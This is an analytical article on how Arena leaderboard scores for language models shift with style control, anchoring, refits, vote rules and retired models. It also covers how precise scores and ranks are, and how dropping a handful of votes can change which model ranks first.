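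Style control could easily have caused this. Under the worked example's assumptions, a loss of 18 points is less than half the penalty for writing twice as much as one's opponents. The direction also fits, since style control lowered most of Google's models in the top 50 of the June leaderboard and raised 11 of OpenAI's 14. Before any adjustment for style, o1 was only fifth in the 2025 edition's chart for January 2025, behind three Gemini models and ChatGPT-4o.

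Refits may also have contributed. Between the two editions, Arena tightened its vote filters, gave rare pairings more weight and rebuilt its data pipeline. On 8 September 2025 it also began removing image requests from the text votes. Arena did not report how many points any of these changes moved a model, though it said that the new pipeline barely affected the rankings. The later refits could have affected the February 2025 entry only if Arena recalculated it for the history that Stanford HAI exported.

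The jump in level makes it likely that Arena later recalculated the scores in some way, but it doesn't prove that Arena repeated the whole fit, because changing the anchor only requires adding a constant. Style control probably accounts for most of the 18-point difference, and refits for a few points at most. The new dataset can be used to test this. If the uncontrolled entry for February 2025 still has the 23-point gap and the style-controlled entry for the same day has the 5-point gap, style control explains the whole difference.

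The 2026 edition also mixes the two kinds of score in one sentence. It compares a spread of "roughly 97 points" among the top four models in the previous year's report with fewer than 25 points in March 2026. The earlier spread is the gap between Google (1,385) and xAI (1,288) in scores without style control, while the later one is the gap between Anthropic (1,503) and OpenAI (1,481) with style control.

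The leading companies may really have drawn closer together, but the starting figure of 97 was probably too high. Anthropic was in fifth place in the 2025 edition, only four points behind xAI. Style control tends to raise the scores of Anthropic's models, so it would probably have moved the company into fourth place and reduced the spread. A fair comparison would use style-controlled scores for both years.

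### Why Search Arena stayed with uncontrolled scores

On 26 August 2025, Arena announced the opposite default for Search Arena, where models search the web before answering. The leaderboard, which had gone live on 6 August, would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, without style control, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. Arena said it would use this default "while we study search specific style effects".

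Arena did not say what the differences were. If search users only differed in how much they liked long answers, style control could still work, because a fit to search votes can estimate its own coefficients. Style control would be harder if the style features meant something different in search. Extra length and list items in a search answer may be sources, which people using a search tool have good reason to want. Huang and colleagues similarly excluded web-search battles from their main ratings because answers built on search results and citations look different from ordinary chat answers.

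The choice makes a visible difference. In October 2025, LMArena's overview page showed two ranks for each search model. The first follows the order of the displayed scores, and the second is presumably the rank with style control. If so, these are the changes:

| Search model | Rank by displayed score | Second rank |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 1 | 3 |
| o3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 3 |
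| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 2 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |

The pattern resembles the one in the June text ranking, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models rising and xAI's falling.

The changelog up to 26 October 2026 records no decision to change the search default, so the default is probably still the ranking without style control. The dataset also includes a style-controlled search leaderboard. When a developer quotes its default text and search ranks side by side, probably only the text rank is adjusted for style.

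## Comparing scores from different dates

Scores from different dates can be hard to compare, even when both use style control or neither does. Fixing the anchor, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 points in every calculation holds that model's score constant, but the voters, their prompts, the other models and the scoring method can all change. LMArena's July 2025 statement that the fixed anchor makes scores comparable across periods is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

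### What a fixed anchor leaves free

Suppose Arena's users start asking harder questions, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from December 2023, loses more often as a result. Its score is fixed, so the fit raises the other models' scores instead, and on a chart they would all seem to have improved.

Open-weight models are useful for checking how much scores move, because published weights don't change. The table compares seven such models' scores on the LMSYS leaderboard of 7 December 2023 with scores collected by early 2025 for *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

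| Model | December 2023 | Early 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B-Chat | 1,102 | 1,111 | +9 |
| WizardLM-70B | 1,096 | 1,106 | +10 |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 1,083 | 1,088 | +5 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 1,077 | 1,076 | −1 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 1,075 | 1,074 | −1 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 1,069 | 1,093 | +24 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 1,045 | 1,053 | +8 |

Style control can't explain the changes. It did not exist in 2023, and the later scores were almost certainly calculated without it too, because Pimpale and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini 27 points above Claude 3 Opus. Style control had ranked Opus higher.

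A new anchor could account for part of the typical rise of about 8 points, since Mixtral came out a few days after the first leaderboard. But changing the anchor moves every score by the same amount, so it can't explain why Llama-2-70B gained 24 points while two other models each lost one. Starling led Llama by 14 points in 2023 and trailed it by 5 in 2025. Llama had 8,659 votes in 2023, more than any of the other six models, so its rise is probably not just noise. More likely, later voters, prompts or opponents suited it better.

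### Do new models take points from old ones?

People often explain a falling score by saying that newer and better models take points from older ones. This argument came up repeatedly on Hacker News in May 2026, after a programmer called mayerwin posted *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a chart of the leading labs' Arena scores over time. One commenter thought an unchanged model's score was mathematically guaranteed to fall as better models arrived.

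Under online Elo, the winner of each battle gains exactly the points that the loser gives up, so a newcomer that starts at 1,000 and climbs to 1,400 has taken 400 points from its opponents. The Bradley–Terry fit that replaced online Elo in December 2023 recalculates every model's strength from scratch, so no points pass from one model to another.

The invented models Ash, Birch and Cedar illustrate the difference. As in the two-pairing example, Ash has beaten Birch 60 to 40, Birch has beaten Cedar 150 to 50, and Cedar is the anchor. A strong new model, Elm, then has 100 battles against Ash and 100 against Birch. The table gives the new scores for three possible sets of results.

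| Elm's results | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm has not arrived yet | 1,375 | 1,305 | 1,114 | – |
| 64 wins against Ash, 73 against Birch | 1,376 | 1,305 | 1,114 | 1,477 |
| 73 wins against Ash, 64 against Birch | 1,332 | 1,305 | 1,114 | 1,453 |
| 55 wins against Ash, 80 against Birch | 1,416 | 1,305 | 1,114 | 1,491 |

In the second row, Elm comfortably beats both models, but the old scores hardly move because its results are close to what we should expect from a model 100 points above Ash, which is about 64 wins against Ash and 73 against Birch. In the third row, Elm has the same total number of wins but does better against Ash than against Birch. This suggests that Ash is weaker than its earlier results implied, so its score drops by more than 40 points. The results in the last row suggest the opposite, so adding Elm raises Ash's score by about 40 points, even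 though Elm beats it.

A new model can therefore raise or lower old scores, but only when its results don't fit them. One of the Hacker News commenters pointed out that the other labs' scores on mayerwin's chart did not drop when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in June 2025.

### Follow-up votes since May 2025

Arena can also move many scores at once by changing what counts as a battle. The site LMArena relaunched on 27 May 2025 lets users continue a conversation after voting. It draws two new models and gives both the conversation so far, including the winning answer from the previous round. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model instead receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen. The user then votes again, and that vote also counts.

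About 30% of the votes that LMArena analysed were follow-ups of this kind, and one session had 118 votes. To measure their effect, LMArena calculated style-controlled scores from first votes only and compared them with scores from all votes. Including the follow-ups lowered the scores of all the Gemini models. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B also scored noticeably lower, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick scored higher.

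The Gemini models seem to have had trouble continuing other developers' answers. When the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results declined much less between the first and second votes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's declined even less. The same test gave mixed results for OpenAI's models.

LMArena took Claude's gain as a sign of strength in longer conversations. That may be right, but people who keep chatting may also ask different questions from those who stop after one vote. Either way, a Gemini score from early May 2025 and one from July are based on somewhat different tasks, so a small decline between them is poor evidence that the model got worse.

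### The 2026 changes

Arena reported that its new data pipeline of 13 January 2026 barely changed the rankings, but the scores could still have jumped. If every model except the anchor gained ten points, the ranking would stay almost the same, but a chart of scores over time would show all those models rising on that date.

Arena also applies some new rules to old votes. On 16 October 2025 it retroactively removed prompts that merely looked like code, such as Markdown text, from the coding category. A model's coding score could change that day because Arena had reclassified battles from months earlier.

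The change of 12 May 2026 changed the mix of votes more. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into blind battles between two randomly drawn models. On 12 May it began counting votes from these battles and planned to add the ones from March to May gradually over the following month. Arena warned that scores might "shift slightly".

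As mentioned earlier, Arena found two biases in these battles and added a column to the regression for each. With the new terms, the chance that the model on the left wins becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + style terms + d + s × m)))

Here d is the advantage of the left-hand position, which applies only in battles from direct chats, and s is the advantage of having the same developer as the model that answered earlier in the conversation. The natural way to code m is 1 if only the left model shares that developer, −1 if only the right model does, and 0 otherwise. Arena named the two columns in its changelog but gave no values for d or s.

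The correction for position probably matters less. If Arena assigns the sides at random, each model appears on the left about as often as on the right, and the bias mostly cancels out. The advantage of a shared developer doesn't cancel out, because if most people choose to chat with one company's models, that company's other models will appear in favourable conversations more often than their rivals. Without the correction, a company's popularity would raise its models' scores.

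Neither column adjusts for the type of request. Direct chats contain more coding, longer queries and harder prompts, so a model that is good at these can gain points without having improved. The gain reflects how well the model handles the new mix of requests, but it makes the score harder to compare with one from April.

Arena described the shared-developer correction only for battles from direct chats. The 2025 follow-up votes showed a similar pattern for Gemini, and if the correction doesn't cover them, some of the effect remains in the scores.

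### Retired models and the links between periods

Chains of battles connect a model from 2023 to one from 2026, often through models that met both older and newer opponents. Once Arena stops showing a model in battles, no new votes link it to other models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that by spring 2025, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models contained only 47. These included 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of open ones. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

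The retirement policy at that time also tended to remove the most useful links between periods: older models that still received votes alongside their successors. LMArena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its developer had released two newer models in the same series.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model when the mix of prompts changes. They gave four models, A to D, different strengths on two tasks. B beat D 90% of the time on one task but 20% on the other. Most of the first 1,000 battles used the task that favoured B, and most of the next 1,000 used the other. They then fitted Arena's rating model twice, once with D taking part throughout and once with D retired halfway.

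Retiring D changed the whole ranking. D had missed most of the battles on its better task, so it ranked too low. A also ranked too low, and B and C ranked too high, because the fit still used D's old results to place them.

These preferences are extreme. The gap between B and D changes by more than 600 points between the tasks, reversing their order. GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-70b varied almost as much between programming games and film recommendations, but GPT-4 stayed ahead in both. The simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much this has distorted Arena's.

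In a second simulation, seven models with known ratings were compared in 2,000 battles. The fit recovered the right order when every pair could be matched, but misplaced four of the seven models when each was paired with only some of the others. Missing matchups can also leave no finite set of scores that fits the votes best. To rule this out, each group must have at least one win against the other, however the models are divided into two groups.

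Arena is not close to that point as long as it keeps using old battles. In August 2025 it confirmed that battles against retired models still count, even if those models are no longer on the leaderboard. This keeps the old links in place but can't update them. In the first simulation, D's old battles also stayed in the fit, and the ranking was still wrong.

In its reply to the paper, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It disputed several of the paper's other claims but did not discuss the retirement simulations. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* then introduced a public list of models retired from battles, starting on 15 June 2025.

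### The rule of 159 points a year

Despite these problems, people use Arena scores to measure the speed of AI progress. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores and release dates of leading models, as a step towards forecasting how future models would do on tests of software engineering and other work. The line is

score = 159.42 × release date in years − 321,514.88

At this rate, the best model of one year should win about 71% of its battles against the best model of the year before. The line predicts a score of 1,406 for GPT-5, released in early August 2025 (2025.6). GPT-5-high, the version set to reason longest, scored 1,442. That 36-point lead corresponds to winning 55% of battles against a model on the line, or to nearly three months of progress at the predicted pace. Other models from that summer also scored above the line, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 71 points and the May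 version of DeepSeek-R1 by 43.

GPT-5's score above the trend line doesn't show that progress sped up, because Pimpale and colleagues used uncontrolled scores, while the default scores in August 2025 were style-controlled. LMArena had also probably raised the level of those default scores since April. By October, a version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 had a default score of 1,440, which is 92 points above the line and almost level with GPT-5-high. This older model beat the trend by more than GPT-5 did, and a speed-up that came after it can't explain that.

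The line was also too low for some leading models from the start. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 1,335, which is 31 points more than the line predicts for that date. This is probably because the line describes open-weight models. One of their tables lists 51 of these, the latest from September 2024. A line through those that set a record on release rises by 154 to 160 points a year, depending on whether one includes models with missing training data.

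Another of their tables includes proprietary models. A line through its record-setters rises by only about 77 points a year and predicts roughly 1,370 for GPT-5, which would double the excess to more than 70 points. The size of the "excess" therefore depends heavily on which models one counts as leading. The second line isn't a better forecast, because it rests on just seven models, one of them with a doubtful release date.

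Apart from greater ability, GPT-5's 36 extra points could reflect:

- the switch from uncontrolled to style-controlled scores, and the later change in their level
- the follow-up votes, stricter filters and new weighting that LMArena introduced between May and July 2025
- different users or prompts
- a line fitted to too few models, or to the wrong ones
- answers that are more persuasive or pleasant without being more correct

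Pimpale and colleagues warned that a score has meaning only relative to the other models in the same calculation. They advised reading a forecast of 1,400, for example, as a prediction of how a model would compare with the models of early 2025. A fairer test of the trend would refit the line using scores for old and new models from one recent leaderboard, either all with style control or all without it.

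Arena's chart of progress shows the average score of its top five text models rising from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 in spring 2026. On a single scale, a gap of 500 points would mean that the higher-rated model wins about 95% of the time. But if the early figures are the scores as published in 2023, they come from online Elo and are not on the same scale as the recent ones.

### Falling scores and secret degradation

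Many users suspect that AI companies quietly make their models worse after launch, for example by running them at lower numerical precision to save money. *Arena AI Model ELO History* is a chart meant, according to its page, to expose "hidden nerfing, censorship, and quantization." It has one curve per lab, which follows the lab's highest-rated flagship model at each date, and it presents any decline between releases as degradation.

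The suspicion has some basis, because companies can change a hosted model without telling anyone. According to LMSYS, the service Arena used to access GPT-4 switched automatically from the March version to the June version on 27 June 2023. Arena now tries to test fixed, dated versions.

A decline in a refitted score is weak evidence that the model itself has changed. New prompts, unexpected results from new models and Arena's own revisions can all lower a score. So can chance, because a curve that always follows the highest-rated model will tend to pick models that were lucky in their early votes, and their scores then fall as more votes arrive. Arena estimates that if a developer tests 50 variants and releases the best, its score can start about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. The model could lose those points as new votes arrive, without any change to its weights.

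In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter who works at OpenAI denied that the company switches to lower-precision models under heavy load. Other commenters argued over whether only American models showed a decline. Such a pattern would not settle whether companies had degraded their models, because the follow-up votes of 2025 affected some developers' models more than others.

Better evidence would come from comparing a hosted model with open-weight models whose weights and settings have not changed. If the hosted model's win rate against several of them fell on similar prompts, while their results against one another stayed the same, a change in the hosted model would be the likely cause. Detecting a drop of 20 rating points with reasonable confidence would take roughly 4,700 decisive votes before the suspected change and as many after it. A single pair of models on Arena typically has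 tens or hundreds of battles, so reaching that number would require combining many pairs.

A direct comparison would be better still. LMSYS set one up when it put the March version of GPT-4 back on the site so that the same users could vote on both versions. If a model's old version wasn't preserved, researchers can run a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals and grade the answers the same way each time. If the complaint is about the consumer app, both methods should use the app, because Arena generally reaches models through developer APIs, where the system instructions can differ.

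### How to compare two dates

The safest way to compare an old model with a new one is to take both scores from the same snapshot, with style control on or off for both. Anyone who quotes the result should give the date and the kind of score. Converting the gap into a win rate also helps, because a 10-point lead sounds more important than the equivalent 51.4% win rate. If the old model was retired long ago, its votes come from earlier users and prompts, so even this comparison is approximate.

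If the old model is no longer listed, or only two old tables are available, models that appear in both tables can link them. For example, GPT-4-Turbo scored 1,217 in December 2023, and o1 scored 1,335 in Pimpale and colleagues' data from early 2025, a gap of 118 points. The seven open-weight models at the start of this section rose by a median of 8 points between the two lists. Subtracting that rise leaves a gap of 110 points, which gives o1 an expected win rate of 65% against GPT-4-Turbo.

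The individual changes ranged from −1 to +24 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 94 to 119 points, or a win rate of 63 to 66%. o1 is well ahead across that range. A 10-point lead between the same two tables would not have shown which model was stronger.

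## How precise a score and a rank are

Comparing two scores from the same snapshot avoids the problems of changing anchors and methods, but a small gap between them can still be due to chance. Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval with each score. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its High reasoning setting, scored 1,527.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1,518.1 to 1,536.9. These figures are from LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026), which copies them from Arena's public dataset. The margin of error is half the width of the interval, here 9.4 points, and is usually written as ±9.4.

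### What the interval covers

The interval reflects the uncertainty from having only 4,403 votes on this model, since another 4,403 votes would have given a slightly different score. If Arena repeated the voting many times with the same kinds of users and prompts and the same rules, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would give.

The interval doesn't account for differences between Arena's voters and the people a reader cares about. Between two closely matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. If Arena's users choose a model two percentage points more often than a company's own staff would, the model's lead is about 14 rating points too large for that company. More votes from the same users would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

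The interval also doesn't account for the choice of method, such as whether to apply style control. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (Max) scored 1,508 ±5 in Arena's table without style control, 7 points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder (Max) at 1,501 ±8. With style control, the same votes put Opus 18 points behind, at 1,491 ±5 against 1,509 ±8 for Muse Wonder.

A change in the level of all scores doesn't show up either. Arena once fixed Mixtral-8x7B's score at 1,114 points, but its table from mid-November 2026 lists the model at 1,197 ±4.

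The usual calculation of these intervals also treats every vote as independent. But some people vote many times, and someone who likes terse answers will probably like them in every battle, so ten votes from one person provide less information than ten votes from ten people. Arena doesn't mention grouping votes by user in its changelog or its announcement of the Arena-Rank software. If it doesn't group them, its intervals are somewhat too narrow.

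### From resampling to a formula

Arena first calculated its intervals with the bootstrap, a method that imitates repeated voting. A computer draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It fits all the scores to this new set, then repeats the process many times. The spread of a model's scores gives its interval.

In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues compared a version of the bootstrap with a formula called the sandwich estimate. The formula combines how quickly the fit gets worse as a score moves away from its best value with how much individual votes disagree about where the score should be. It needs only one fit, and with enough votes it works even if the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right. They chose it because it gave narrower intervals in large simulated samples.

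The public leaderboard still used the bootstrap until 23 July 2025, when LMArena replaced it with a formula of this kind. The two methods gave nearly identical intervals, but repeatedly refitting hundreds of models had become slow. The intervals widened that day because LMArena also began giving more weight to rare pairings.

### How many battles it takes to separate two models

When two closely matched models meet in n battles without ties, the standard error of the observed win rate (the typical size of its random error) is 0.5/√n. With 10,000 battles, that is half a percentage point.

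On Arena's scale, a win rate of p corresponds to this gap:

gap = 174 × ln(p / (1 − p))

Near p = 0.5, the gap changes by 174 × 4, or about 695 points, for each unit of p. This is where the 7 points per percentage point come from. The standard error of the gap is therefore

695 × 0.5/√n ≈ 347/√n

A 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 681/√n.

| Direct battles | 95% margin on the gap |
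|---|---|
| 100 | ±68 points |
| 1,000 | ±22 points |
| 10,000 | ±7 points |
| 18,500 | ±5 points |
| 464,000 | ±1 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many battles. About 18,500 battles bring it down to 5 points, but a true 5-point gap would then be distinguishable from zero only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 38,000 battles.

### Why real intervals differ from this

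Most of the evidence about two leading models comes from their battles against other models. Suppose two models have no battles against each other, but each has 10,000 against the same third model of similar strength. The errors of the two comparisons combine, and the margin on the gap between the two models is ±9.6 points. If all 20,000 battles had been between the two models, the margin would be ±4.8 points.

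Ties narrow the intervals but don't make it easier to tell models apart, because only decisive votes help show which of two closely matched models is better. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,526 ±10 with ties included, 19 points ahead of the model in fourth place. In Arena's version without ties, it scored 1,550 ±13 and led the same model by 24 points. Leaving out ties increased both the lead and the margin of error by roughly 30%, so the lead was about as clear as before.

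The extra weight for rare pairings also makes scores less precise. Suppose a model fights 900 battles against one opponent and 100 against another, and we know both opponents' strengths. If every vote counts equally, the margin on the model's score is ±22 points. If each pairing gets half the total weight, the margin grows to ±36, as if there were only 360 votes.

Style control adds hardly any noise, because all models share the same few style coefficients and Arena estimates them from millions of votes. On 22 October 2026, the margin of error for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (High) was about 7 points both with and without style control.

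The next table compares published margins from October 2026 with those from the simple formula, assuming that 24% of battles are ties, as in the November data. The formula treats the opponents' strengths as known and gives every vote the same weight.

| Model | Votes | Simple formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 4,403 | ±8.9 | ±9.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 10,083 | ±5.9 | ±6.6 |
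| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 16,343 | ±4.6 | ±5.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 44,253 | ±2.8 | ±4.2 |

The formula works well for new models but understates the uncertainty for those with many votes. Reweighting probably explains part of the difference. Another part may come from shared uncertainty about how far the leading models stand above the older ones. An error there moves all the leading models' scores up or down together, so it cancels out when we compare those models with each other. The gaps between them may therefore be slightly more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

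### Raw rank and rank spread

Between October and December 2025, Arena stopped giving several models the same rank. Each model now has a raw rank, which is simply its place in the order of scores, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank it could plausibly have. Arena calculates the spread from the intervals:

- best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end
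- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

Here are the results for five invented models:

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 1,500 ±8 | 1,492 to 1,508 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Larch | 1,494 ±4 | 1,490 to 1,498 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Maple | 1,488 ±7 | 1,481 to 1,495 | 3 | 1–4 |
| Oak | 1,483 ±5 | 1,478 to 1,488 | 4 | 3–4 |
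| Pine | 1,470 ±5 | 1,465 to 1,475 | 5 | 5–5 |

The intervals of Hazel and Larch lie entirely above Oak's, so Oak's best possible rank is third. Maple's interval overlaps Oak's, so Oak could be third or fourth. Pine's interval lies entirely below Oak's, so Oak can't be fifth.

Arena says that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap". This definition is very loose: it would count Hazel and Oak as tied because both could be third, even though Hazel's lowest plausible score is above Oak's highest. Rank spreads are useful for showing which positions a model could hold, but they are a poor test of whether one model is better than another.

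### Overlapping intervals and lucky leaders

Even two overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. The intervals of Hazel and Maple overlap between 1,492 and 1,495. For Maple to be the better model, however, Hazel's score would have to be too high and Maple's too low, both by a fair amount, which is less likely than either error alone. If the errors are independent, the margin on the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

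√(8² + 7²) = 10.6

Hazel's 12-point lead is larger than this, so it is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Any two scores with margins of ±5 have overlapping intervals until they are 10 points apart, but a gap of just over 7 points is enough to be statistically significant.

This calculation assumes that the two models were chosen in advance. The model at the top of a leaderboard is there partly by luck. Suppose ten models are equally good and each score has a margin of ±5. The highest score will on average be about 4 points too high. The top and bottom models will also differ significantly by the 95% test more than 60% of the time, even though they are equally good.

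With 427 models on the text leaderboard, about 21 of the 95% intervals can be expected to miss the values they estimate, even if everything works as intended. Chiang and colleagues proposed ranking models from a joint confidence set, which limits the chance of an error anywhere in the table. A simple correction for 427 models would make every interval about twice as wide. Arena's published margins are close to those for a single model, so they don't appear to include such a correction. A leader that barely passes the two-model test may well not be the best model.

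### The top of the table in 2026

In Stanford HAI's figures for March 2026, the best models from the four leading companies scored 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481. Stanford HAI gives no intervals, but CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* (2026) shows margins of ±6 for two leading models that spring, each with 12,000 to 13,000 votes. If all four models had margins of ±6, the margin on the gap between any two would be about 8.5 points. Anthropic's 8-point lead over the second company would be slightly smaller than that margin, and its 9-point lead over the third slightly larger. If each model's margin were ±5, both leads would exceed the margin on the gap. The scores are therefore too close to settle which company was first, but they place OpenAI's best model, at 1,481, below the other three.

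By mid-November, Google had moved ahead. The table shows the top six places on Arena's leaderboard with style control. The model names come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site. The last column uses the square-root rule.

| Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,526 ±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
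| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,522 ±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 4 ±11 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,511 ±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 15 ±12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 ±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 19 ±12 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,504 ±4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 22 ±11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 ±3 | 84,375 | 3–11 | 23 ±10 |

Carbon and Argon are too close to rank, but both lead Muse Wonder by more than the margin of error on the gap, since Argon leads it by 11 ±8 points. So it is fairly safe to say that a Google model was first.

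A third Google model, Gemini 4 Neon (High), joined the table a few days later. It had 1,518 points on Arena's page of 18 November and 1,513 ±9 in the list IT之家 published on 23 November. A five-point drop is unremarkable for a model with only 5,555 votes. In the 23 November list, Carbon had 1,527 ±10 and Argon 1,520 ±5, a gap of 7 ±11 points. On 30 November, IT之家 reported the top four scores as 1,527, 1,520, 1,512 and 1,512, with Neon third at a higher reasoning setting.

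Carbon is still probably the better of the top two models. Its 7-point lead, with a margin of error of ±11, gives odds of roughly 8 to 1 in its favour, before allowing for the luck that tends to help a model reach the top. It may be some time before we know which is better, because Carbon's vote count fell from 4,403 on 28 October to 4,262 in the list of 23 November, while Argon's rose past 27,000. Even if Arena knew Argon's score exactly, Carbon's own margin of error would be larger than the 7-point gap.

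### Claims of first place

News reports often announce a leader without giving the margin. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, DeepLearning.AI reported in *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* that the model led the text, web development and vision leaderboards. In July 2026, Elmarhar (2026) named Claude Fable 5 the new leader in an article titled *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King*. IT之家 reported on 7 September that Fable 5 had kept first place, and on 16 November it ran a headline about Carbon's strong debut at the top.

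The next table compares these claims with the text leaderboard on the nearest date with available intervals. The December figures come from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), and the August figures come from IT之家.

| Claimed leader | Date of scores | Leader | Second place | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 December 2025 | 1,491 ±7 | 1,481 ±7 | 10 ±10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 August 2026 | 1,509 ±6 | 1,505 ±4 | 4 ±7 |
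| Claude Fable 5 | 7 September 2026 | 1,507 ±5 | 1,505 ±4 | 2 ±6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | mid-November 2026 | 1,526 ±10 | 1,522 ±5 | 4 ±11 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the best case, but its 10-point lead over xAI's model is right at the limit of what the scores can distinguish, and LMArena's rank spreads allowed either model to be first. That is also a small lead to describe with the word "dominates."

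The "new king" of July scored too close to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company, to be ranked above it with confidence. Elmarhar's article also listed Anthropic models in all of the top five places. MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a bank's summary with data from two days later, had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in fifth. Both could be right, because models with close scores can swap places from one snapshot to the next. MUFG listed only the ranks, so its readers couldn't see how close the scores were.

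IT之家 was more careful in its text than in its headline. It treats gaps within the margin of error as ties, and its November article described Carbon and Argon as joint first.

Arena's summary pages also leave out the margin of error. On 22 November, Arena (2026) described Carbon as "7 points above rank 2". For prompts about software and IT services, Arena listed it as "1 point above rank 2", with 1,549 points against 1,548. Confirming a 1-point lead would take about 464,000 battles between the two models, more than 100 times Carbon's total against all opponents.

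Rankings for single categories need particular care because each is based on fewer votes. In one category table of 23 December 2025, LMArena ranked a Google model third with 1,520 ±36 points from 290 votes and a rank spread of 1 to 22. A Baidu model in sixth place had 204 votes and a rank spread of 1 to 55.

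## How a few votes or extra submissions can change the order

A lead can be statistically clear and still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose Ash and Birch, two of the invented models from earlier, meet 10,000 times without ties and Ash wins 5,100 battles. Two equally good models would finish that far apart less than one time in 20, so Ash is probably better. But deleting 201 of Ash's wins, about 2% of the votes, would put Birch ahead. If Ash instead won 501,000 battles out of a million, the evidence that Ash is better would be just as strong. Deleting 2,001 of those wins, or 0.2% of the votes, would then reverse the order.

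With more votes, a leaderboard can detect smaller leads, and a smaller share of the votes can undo them. Confidence intervals show how much a score would vary with a different random set of votes, so they don't measure how easily the order could change if someone chose the votes deliberately.

### The two votes that decided first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They couldn't try every set, because the 57,477 votes in the Arena release they used form 1.65 billion pairs alone. Instead, they used one fit to estimate how much each vote affected the gap between two models, then deleted the votes with the largest effect and ran the whole fit again. The new fit confirmed each change they report, but the search could have missed a smaller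 set.

Surprising results change a model's score the most. Suppose a model has fought 5,000 battles, nearly all against opponents of its own strength. Deleting one loss to such an opponent would raise its score by about 0.07 points, while deleting one loss to a weak model that it had a 90% chance of beating would raise it by about 0.13.

In the Arena data, deleting two votes moved OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. It had lost both battles to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Two votes can change the order only if the leaders are almost level, probably less than a point apart.

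| Data | Who or what decided each contest | Contests | Deletions that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
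| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The ranking on MT-bench, a benchmark of 80 carefully designed questions, was much harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged the answers and the questions separated models better. The table only partly supports this. When a language model replaced the experts, MT-bench still needed a far larger share of deletions than any of the arenas, so expert judgment can't be the whole explanation. First place in basketball was almost as easy to overturn as on Chatbot Arena, even though basketball results don't depend on voters' opinions. Huang and colleagues also found that the size of the lead matters. MT-bench compared only six models, and GPT-4 may have had a larger lead over its nearest rival, Claude-v1.

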